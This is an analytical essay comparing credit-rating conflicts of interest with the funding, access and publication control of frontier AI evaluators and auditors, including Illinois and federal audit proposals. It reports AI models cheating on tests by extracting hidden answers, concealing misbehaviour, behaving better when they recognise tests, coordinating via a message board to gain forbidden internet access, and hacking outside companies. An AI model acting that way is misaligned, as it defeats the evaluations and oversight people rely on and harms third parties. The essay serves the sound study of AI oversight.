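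The agencies that tried the investor-pays model in the United States were moving away from it by 2011. Only three of the ten registered agencies still relied mainly on subscribers. *SEC report on credit rating agencies* (2011), on Jim Hamilton's blog, notes that two of these three had begun seeking more work from issuers, apparently in asset-backed securities.

### Paying for careful work

In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, nobody initially knows whether a project is good, and the rating agency can find out more by doing costly work that nobody else can observe. The agency does less of this work when the issuer orders and pays for the rating than when investors do, so issuer-ordered ratings contain more errors. This happens even if the agency never lies and the issuer can't shop for a better rating.

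But investors order too many ratings, including some whose information is worth less to society than it costs. Having investors pay makes ratings more accurate but can leave society worse off. Which arrangement is better depends on how likely people think the project is to be good before anyone investigates it.

A rating agency has a reason to work hard only if its pay depends on whether the rating proves right, no matter who orders the rating. Proposals that pay the same fee whatever happens don't give it that reason. Providing one is expensive when mistakes rarely come to light.

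Suppose careful analysis costs a rating agency $40,000. In a downturn, a rating proves right 90% of the time if the agency did the work and 70% if it didn't. In good years, every rating appears right. If a downturn were certain, a $200,000 bonus for a correct rating would be just enough to justify careful work. If the chance of a downturn is only one in five, careful work raises the chance of earning the bonus from 94% to 98%, so the bonus has to be $1 million.

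The payer could save money by paying the $1 million only for ratings that survived a downturn. This would reduce the average payment from $980,000 to $180,000 without weakening the incentive. But the agency might have to wait decades to be paid, and its managers and analysts might have left by then.

Pay that depends on accuracy can also make an agency lose money by admitting a mistake. In a two-period version of Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, an agency has the strongest incentive to produce a good initial rating if it is paid only when it keeps that rating and the project performs accordingly. An agency that has already made a mistake then has no reason to investigate further. The best compromise pays something for a corrected rating, but still too little to make the agency correct its mistakes quickly.

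### Removing ratings from regulation

In Dodd-Frank, Congress also tried to reduce the value of the regulatory licence that rating agencies sell. Section 939 removed references to ratings from several laws, and section 939A required federal agencies to replace them in their own rules with other measures of creditworthiness. If this had removed the capital advantage of AAA debt, the insurer in the earlier example would no longer have gained from buying a AAA-rated security that deserved only an AA.

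Partnoy argues in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017) that regulators nevertheless kept referring to ratings and that regulated institutions still relied on them mechanically. The federal requirement also didn't cover state rules that use ratings to set insurers' capital, and those rules now support the market for private ratings. Jeon and Lovo point out that investment guidelines and private contracts use ratings too, so much of the demand would remain even if no law referred to them.

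Some reformers opposed removing all ratings from financial regulation. Demos argued that investors couldn't assess complex securities without reliable guidance, so it was better to make the ratings more accurate. Partnoy thinks both regulators and investors should rely on them less. They disagree partly about whether better incentives can make ratings accurate enough to justify using them in regulation.

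### Inspections that don't identify the agency

Dodd-Frank created the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings, which inspects every registered agency each year. The office's director, Kane (2020), explained that it can check whether an agency follows its own methods.

These inspections could strengthen the discipline of reputation by revealing careless work before securities default. In 2015, for example, examiners found that one agency had left part of a structured-finance model out of its calculations, which made its initial ratings too optimistic. But the SEC's reports don't name the agencies responsible, so investors can't tell whose ratings to trust less. Partnoy argues that this spares the agencies any damage to their reputation.

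### Making agencies easier to sue

Agencies had long been exempt from a rule that makes experts liable for misleading statements in the documents used to sell securities. Dodd-Frank removed the exemption in July 2010. The large agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings in those documents. SEC rules required issuers of publicly registered asset-backed securities to disclose ratings used in the sale, so the refusal threatened to stop new deals. Within days the SEC allowed issuers to leave the ratings out, and it later extended the permission indefinitely. Partnoy says this made the reform ineffective.

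Dodd-Frank also made it easier for investors to bring fraud claims against agencies by allowing them to cite an agency's reckless failure to investigate the facts behind a rating. The agencies continued to argue in court that ratings were opinions protected as free speech, although the government later obtained large settlements over their pre-crisis ratings.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang tested whether the new law improved corporate ratings. They found that agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, meaning low ratings for companies that did not later default. Downgrades also became less informative to investors. These changes remained after they controlled for economic conditions and differences between companies. They concluded that the law made agencies more cautious without making their ratings more accurate.

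This could happen because investors sue over ratings that were too high but have little reason to sue over ratings that were too low. An agency can therefore reduce its legal risk by lowering every doubtful rating, without learning anything new about the companies. Dimitrov and colleagues found stronger effects in industries where Fitch had a small share. They argue that Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect there, so concern for reputation may have made ratings less useful.

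deHaan's contrary findings leave the harm from liability far from certain. If Partnoy is right that the SEC undid much of the increase in liability, a small effect is what one would expect. Agencies might still have become cautious because they feared lawsuits that never came. Neither study tells us how much liability would improve structured ratings, where the agencies had more room to be too generous.

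## Who evaluates frontier AI models and who pays them

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, test their own models and sometimes let outside organisations test them too. No US law in force in December 2026 requires outside testing, so the developer usually decides who can test a model, what they can see and when. Payment is less like that in the ratings business, where issuers pay for their own ratings. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, takes no money from developers, and governments run two others.

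### Measuring, judging and auditing

An evaluator may measure what a model can do, judge whether it is safe enough to release, or audit whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. A safety framework is a published plan that lists the capabilities the developer considers dangerous and the safeguards they require.

Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model solves more than 80% of a set of hacking tasks. An evaluator measures 75%, and an auditor confirms that the developer ran the test and applied the framework's rule. Both can be right even if the 80% limit is far too high, because only someone judging the model's safety would have to ask whether the limit is appropriate.

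Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, similarly distinguishes producing facts from weighing evidence. The two require different skills, and Buck doubts that one organisation should do both. Buck also suspects that outsiders should produce only a small part of the facts that matter when the risks are greatest.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it worried that the model might have recognised that it was being tested in some of Anthropic's evaluations. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey that Anthropic cited. These reviews have no legal force, and Anthropic still decides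 what to release.

Audits of compliance with a safety framework are much less established. Buck's list of existing and proposed assessments includes third-party compliance reviews only as a proposal.

### Funding, access and control of publication

Donors fund METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments. It does accept free access to models and many free tokens, the units of text that developers use to set charges. The European AI Office pays it a small amount for technical advice.

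METR lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China. Anyone can download those models, so METR didn't need the developers' permission.

Apollo Research mainly tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, because as a nonprofit it would struggle to meet growing demand for its evaluations. Investors have funded a new product arm, which is building tools to monitor AI coding agents and prioritizing companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents. Apollo may therefore sell products to developers whose models it evaluates. It has reserved two board seats for independent directors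 who can put its mission ahead of other considerations, although the second seat will exist only once the board grows.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated for their work. This clearly sets Apollo apart from METR, but we can't tell from it how much of Apollo's income comes from any one developer.

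Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments since August 2024, of which 12 were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. The findings appear mainly in system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models and therefore control. Some findings were unflattering, such as that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had studied before. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

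The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is also one of METR's funders. AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The UK government says the institute tests leading systems before and after release, and that developers use the results to strengthen their safeguards. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

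The US government's evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2025 CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had given both CAISI and AISI access to models, training data and the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. The companies announced that work on their own websites. CAISI has also evaluated DeepSeek's models, which it could do without the developer's help.

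Governments can influence a release even when the testing is voluntary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company was starting the release with a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to.

Developers also use commercial testers, such as cybersecurity firms that try to break into their systems. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm their own results or supplement their expertise. The developer decides when an assessment is appropriate, and it normally chooses and pays the firm under a contract the public seldom sees.

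### From access to publication: METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) received the final version and a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation in June. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

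The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts. The time horizon could be below 20 hours, above 20 hours or about 20 hours, respectively. METR's actual results varied much more than in this example.

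| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because the measurement had largely failed, METR based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared.

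METR published its summary on 26 June, the day OpenAI released the system card. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

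METR had obtained better terms for a broader exercise earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust.

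The companies could not veto this report, but each could remove non-public details and could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected these decisions.

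Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering" for turning private evidence into a public conclusion without revealing the evidence, and doesn't mean it as an accusation. This practice lets a developer show an evaluator secrets that the developer would never publish, but readers then have to trust the evaluator's reasoning as well as its facts.

### Illinois, other jurisdictions and Congress

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Each developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise.

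The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Before the governor signed the Illinois bill, the law firm McDermott wrote in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* that the fee could not depend on the result and that the two sides could have no other financial interest in each other. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

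The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, according to Latham & Watkins. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor's report must describe any failure to comply with the provisions on safety frameworks and make recommendations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a "high-level summary" rather than the full report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A favourable audit would mean that the developer had followed the rules, but would not establish that its models were safe.

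California and New York also regulate frontier developers' safety frameworks, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Advocates sought audit requirements in both states, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the provisions didn't survive. Developers there can still choose and pay an outside evaluator.

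The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, but it doesn't require an annual outside audit. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer selects the evaluator and pays any fee. Under the Act itself, the European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

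The main proposal in the US Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with colleagues from both parties. It was pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations. Every "very large" developer would have to hire one to assess continuously whether its framework, governance and safeguards kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). PolicyRisk puts the thresholds for this category at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, developers above lower thresholds of $50 million and $1 billion would need an auditor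 to certify that they followed their own frameworks.

The developer would still hire its own verifier, but only from government-licensed organisations. The bill would also override state laws that impose new obligations on developers in areas including audits, according to BillTrack50. If it passed before 2028, it could displace the Illinois requirement before the first audit.

Supporters of the bill point to several incidents that became public in the summer of 2026. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) describe how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to their test. Anthropic then checked its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about these failures only because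 the developers disclosed them. Their argument is more convincing for Anthropic, which had not noticed the break-ins when they happened. Hugging Face had detected suspicious activity itself, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep its incident secret.

Outside testers could have missed these incidents too. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

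### The assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four levels of assurance to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors at the lower levels mainly assess a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them, while those at the higher levels examine the whole organisation and rely less on the company's word.

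| Level | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements and a broader view of the company's risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Greater assurance than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

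Most current assessments use only public information and products. Brundage and colleagues argue that this rarely lets outsiders determine exactly how a test was run, whether its results apply more widely, or whether someone softened or withheld bad findings. When developers grant deeper access, they usually negotiate separate contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An assessment may also become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it.

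Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, all to keep auditors independent. They also want a body to oversee auditors and urgent work on reducing auditors' reliance on income from the companies they audit. Some of the co-authors work at METR and Apollo, which could gain from greater demand for audits, but their work there also gives them direct experience of the access problems they describe.

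Buck objects that *Frontier AI Auditing* combines fact-finding with the analysis of evidence. An auditor might be good at penetrating a developer's computer systems but poor at judging the developer's overall case for safety. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors subcontract or form consortia for skills they lack, though someone would still have to combine the specialists' findings into one conclusion.

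## Where the comparison with AI evaluators holds and where it fails

Nobody pays METR for a favourable report, so the simplest explanation of inflated credit ratings doesn't apply to it. Several other conditions in the reputation models apply to AI evaluators, and more would apply if the law made developers hire and pay auditors.

| Condition | Mortgage and CDO ratings before 2008 | AI evaluation in 2026 | If developers must hire and pay an auditor |
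|---|---|---|---|
| Payment depends on a favourable result | Usually, because a lost deal earned little or nothing | No known fee per favourable result | The fee may be fixed, but the next contract is not |
| Income at stake | 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006 | None at METR, unclear elsewhere; access to models matters more | Possibly most of an auditor's income |
| Chance that an error comes to light | Low until a downturn | High for test scores of public models, low for judgments about risk | Higher if auditors can see internal records |
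| Few large clients | The top five issuers brought 38% to 47% of mortgage deals | All 12 of METR's joint evaluations involved OpenAI or Anthropic | Still only a handful |
| Ability to shop | Issuers could drop an agency and hide its opinion | Developers can choose an evaluator or use none | Developers can choose an auditor but must have one |
| Trusting users | Many buyers of AAA securities | Some, though critics are vocal | Probably more, since a pass would look official |
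| Legal value of a good result | Large | Small so far | Compliance, and perhaps protection in court |

### Access in place of fees

A developer can still put pressure on an evaluator that charges no fee by withholding its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on a developer's cooperation for future access may avoid findings that would endanger that access. METR has acknowledged that its need for good working relationships influenced what it published.

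It matters more because there are so few developers. Suppose an evaluator works with n developers, all equally valuable to it. A critical finding would make the developer concerned leave with probability h. A falsely reassuring one keeps that developer, but with probability p the error comes to light and all n leave. An evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would do better to be lenient whenever

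p < h/n.

If h is 50% and the evaluator works with five developers, it gains from leniency as long as the chance of exposure is below 10%. With 50 developers, that threshold would be 1%. Donations give the evaluator more to lose from exposure if donors would also leave. If they are worth as much to it as access to all five developers, the threshold falls from 10% to 5%. Charitable funding therefore helps discourage leniency, although donors who worry about AI catastrophes might welcome alarming findings more than reassuring ones.

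The result the client wants is also less clear in AI. An issuer always prefers AAA to AA, but a developer could have reasons to want a model's measured time horizon to be higher or lower, because a long one makes the model look both more useful and more dangerous. The pressure should be more one-sided when an evaluator judges whether a model is safe.

An AI developer unhappy with its evaluators can skip outside evaluation instead of looking for a more lenient evaluator. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described Meta, Mistral and xAI as less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic in using outside assessors, and knew of no outside tests of Chinese models before release. Issuers of mortgage securities, by contrast, could rarely do without a rating, because so many buyers needed one.

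For the same reason, evaluators have less power than rating agencies had. An agency that refused a AAA rating could at least force the issuer to look elsewhere. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), a study of firms that certify compliance with AI laws, explains that such a firm has the most influence when its client must have its approval. The UK AI Security Institute had no such power over OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, it took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that would let users get around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

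### Evaluators' mistakes and what followed

Test scores are much easier to check than AAA ratings, whose accuracy is hard to judge before a recession. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data behind its estimates, and once a model is public, other testers can run their own tasks on it.

METR has made at least one documented error in these estimates. In March, METR (2026) described a modelling mistake whose correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The mistake had overstated the models' capabilities, so it risked alarming the public rather than falsely reassuring it. The error did METR no visible harm. OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol three months later, and Anthropic worked with it on Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

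OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which Sol misbehaved and tried to conceal it. In its June evaluation of the model, METR called this "a reassuring sign about OpenAI’s ability to catch catastrophic misalignment", because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies.

OpenAI was already missing warning signs. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that in late May one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. Another team found related evidence on 27 June, the day after METR published. About 1,200 agents used the board to cooperate to cheat on a test, and on 11 July around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI needed another week to work out what was happening.

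METR was therefore too confident in OpenAI's monitoring, but the incident doesn't show that METR misjudged Sol, because an unreleased model ran 95% of the agents. For the same reason, the incident doesn't refute the finding in OpenAI's system card that Sol could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets unaided. METR had also warned that tests before release could not establish whether models were learning to evade monitoring. OpenAI's staff did see several of the signs, and part of the failure was that they didn't connect them.

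METR's broader assessment from the spring holds up better. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR warned about small rogue deployments but also concluded that agents could not hide a large one from "an active investigation by the company". OpenAI was not yet actively investigating when the agents gathered on their message board, so the incident does not contradict that conclusion. The conclusion is also so heavily qualified that few incidents could have refuted it. A careful evaluator has good reason to qualify its conclusions, but this makes errors harder to identify.

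METR kept its standing, and OpenAI brought in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate the incident. It would be harsh to say that METR deserved to lose work, because it had told readers not to treat its June evaluation as robust oversight. Still, the one clear case of misplaced reassurance did the evaluator no harm that outsiders can see.

Bond defaults are public, but this investigation depended on access that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI limited the three researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July and did not give them access to the unreleased model. According to Jackson and Ford, the researchers had six days to examine more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message-board entries. They relied on Sol for much of the analysis, even though Sol had taken part in the activity. METR was also helping to examine a failure of the monitoring it had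 found reassuring two months earlier.

METR wants independently led investigations whenever AI agents cause serious incidents, according to The Decoder. Such investigations would make mistaken judgments more likely to come to light, provided that the developer did not control their scope. Victims can also expose failures. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

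None of these cases shows an evaluator softening a result to please a developer. But the best evidence against the rating agencies came from internal emails and from comparing their ratings with what their own rating models produced, and outsiders have no similar evidence about AI evaluators.

Users may also trust evaluators too readily. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's time horizons depend on contrived software tasks and a small, biased sample of the METR authors' peers, and that experts accepted them anyway. METR publishes enough for sceptics to dispute its estimates, which gives users a better safeguard than mortgage investors had. That safeguard is much weaker when an evaluator's conclusion depends on confidential information.

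### Changing models, test awareness and catastrophe

The loans behind a mortgage security stayed much the same after the agency rated it, but a developer can change an AI system after it has been evaluated by retraining the model, changing how several copies work together, or making the system cheaper to run. Brundage and colleagues say that developers often make such changes without giving outsiders early access to reassess the risk. Automated checks can detect some changes in a public model from its answers. But if a model causes harm after several updates, the evaluator can reasonably say that it tested a different system, and users can't tell whether the original judgment was sound.

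Unlike a mortgage, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test. Suppose 10% of models have a dangerous tendency, testing reveals it 80% of the time, and safe models always pass. A model that passes then has only about a 2% chance of being dangerous. But if dangerous models usually recognise the test and reveal the tendency only 10% of the time, a pass barely lowers the chance, from 10% to about 9%.

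METR observed that Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR also said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, since they might have learned to hide them. An evaluator's record of clean results could therefore mean either that the models behave well or that they conceal bad behavior. A record of repaid bonds does not have this ambiguity. Investors learned little about senior tranches from long periods without defaults, but those periods were never a sign of trouble.

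Reputation disciplines evaluators when careless ones stand to lose more business than careful ones. In a catastrophe bad enough to destroy the market for evaluations, both would lose all their business, so the prospect of losing it would give neither a reason to be careful. They would still want to avoid the catastrophe, like everyone else, but that motive doesn't come from reputation.

Reputation can work against catastrophic risks only if smaller failures come first and show users whose judgments to trust. Booth describes the Hugging Face breach as serious but limited in its immediate consequences, so users could learn from events like it. What they learn will help with catastrophic risks only if the smaller failures have causes similar to those of a catastrophe.

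### The dispute over auditors chosen by developers

Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, draws on the rating agencies' failure in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). He argues that an auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason to grade gently, and that a developer who can choose among auditors will find a lenient one, a problem that more competition would make worse.

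Weil criticizes the kind of licensed private verifier that the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to use. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball have developed versions of the idea, and Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes it to legislators. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five such verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. California's SB 813, which failed, would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits.

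Supporters argue that legislators and agencies know too little about AI to write detailed rules, that fixed rules would soon be out of date, and that competing specialists could keep standards current. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* lists legal protection, insurance cover and a market advantage among the possible rewards for developers that take part. Freedman and Hadfield, writing in Fortune (2026), add that the public has no independent way to tell a developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one.

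The usual reply to Weil's objection is that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier that was too lenient. Weil answers that this requires officials with enough expertise to second-guess technical judgments, and that a government with such officials would need private verifiers less. This is slightly overstated, because rechecking one audit in ten takes fewer experts than doing all ten, so a government might have enough experts to check the verifiers' work but not to replace them. But licensing did not keep credit ratings accurate, and the law still bars the SEC from judging their quality.

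A legal shield would also recreate the regulatory licence that Partnoy described. A developer would want the certificate for the protection it gives in court, even if nobody believed it was strong evidence of safety. Weil adds that a shield encourages developers to do only what earns it and to neglect other ways of reducing risk.

Other critics would keep outside audits but not let developers choose the auditor. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine industries, from aviation to nuclear cybersecurity. It describes auditors chosen by the company as lenient because they want to be chosen again, and publicly appointed auditors as having to compete on quality. It presents these as simplified types, since appointed auditors often have conflicts of interest too, for example from consulting work. For safety-critical tests that need deep access to a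 model, the paper recommends direct involvement by public bodies, which might require hundreds of staff in the United States or the EU. Private firms could do much of the rest under public supervision.

Brundage and colleagues fear that audits could become rubber stamps if auditors compete for developers' contracts. They suggest several other sources of funding, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but say there is too little evidence to recommend one.

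Another option is to make auditors pay for their errors. Some scholars proposed strict liability for rating agencies, which would make an agency pay for a wrong rating even if it had not been negligent. Langenbucher thinks strict liability would suit AI badly, partly because the rules auditors must apply are still changing. Langenbucher would instead accredit auditors, require them to be independent and make them publish their testing methods.

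### Making insurers bear the cost of mistakes

Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and have the insurer replace the verifier. The insurer would assess the developer, or pay a specialist to do it, and set a premium. If it underestimated the risk, it would lose money on claims. It could also require better safeguards as a condition of cover and reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new training run. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims.

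Supporters of private verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark people trust even though manufacturers pay it to test their products. Weil points out that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers can safely pay for the tests today because an appliance's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they insist on a reliable mark. A rogue AI model, however, might harm a company that had never dealt with its developer.

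Insurers would be less likely than paid auditors to ignore risks that produce regular claims. But for rare disasters, they share some of the rating agencies' problems. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause $500 billion of damage and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected damage is $500 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $5 billion would expect to pay $5 million a year, so its premium would reflect only 1% of the expected damage.

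A developer could also shop around for insurance. If three insurers make honest, independent estimates of the annual claims, with a true value of $10 million and a typical error of $4 million, the lowest will average about $6.6 million. Skreta and Veldkamp found the same bias in ratings, except that issuers choose the highest rating rather than the lowest estimate. Insurers that suffer regular losses learn to charge more, but an insurer covering a rare event could underprice it for decades before finding out.

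The mortgage crisis is a further reason for caution, because the banks and insurers that lost $218 billion on CDOs misjudged the risk even though their own money was at stake. Weil accepts that bearing risk is not enough, and would require insurers to hold adequate capital and developers to keep part of the risk.

Weil also concedes that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks, and proposes other measures for them. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as US nuclear operators do. Courts could impose punitive damages after near misses, large enough to reflect the disaster that almost happened. These damages would address catastrophes so severe that no court could hold the developer liable afterwards, because the developer would pay before one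 happened. Weil also argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as stronger containment during tests, reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

A small version of this market exists. According to Fortune (2025), the AI Underwriting Company offers standards, audits and liability cover for AI agents together. The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence* notes that the company's founders have discussed how to avoid the race to the bottom that affected rating agencies. The firm also has an interest in the wider debate. Fortune (2026) lists it among the funders of AVERI, the auditing institute founded by Miles Brundage. Two of the firm's staff co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing*, as did Weil.

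### What mandatory paid audits would change

A legal duty to hire an auditor would remove some of the developers' present power, because they could no longer avoid scrutiny altogether. A law like the one in Illinois would also require them to hand over the materials the auditor needed, so the auditor would depend less on their goodwill for access. If those materials included records of internal incidents, the auditor might find problems that a test of the finished model would miss.

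The same duty would bring in money that evaluators such as METR now refuse. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, which rules out the crudest form of the rating agencies' conflict of interest, but a developer can still hire another evaluator the next year. In Bouvard and Levy's model, a certifier paid a fixed fee in advance could still want a reputation for leniency, because that attracts clients with something to hide.

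Demand would also grow faster than the supply of experienced auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI safety. New firms would probably enter, and Hunt's argument about new products would apply to them because they would have no reputation in this work to lose. They might do the work well, but the public would need much longer to judge their accuracy than a developer would need to find out how accommodating they were.

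In the earlier formula, leniency is profitable when p, the chance of exposure, is less than h/n. The law can't do much to change n, the number of frontier developers, and p may stay low for the gravest risks. But the law could reduce h, the chance that a critical auditor loses the client, by appointing auditors for several years or by letting a regulator decide whether to renew them. With five clients, cutting h from 50% to 5% would lower the chance of exposure needed to deter leniency from 10% to 1%.
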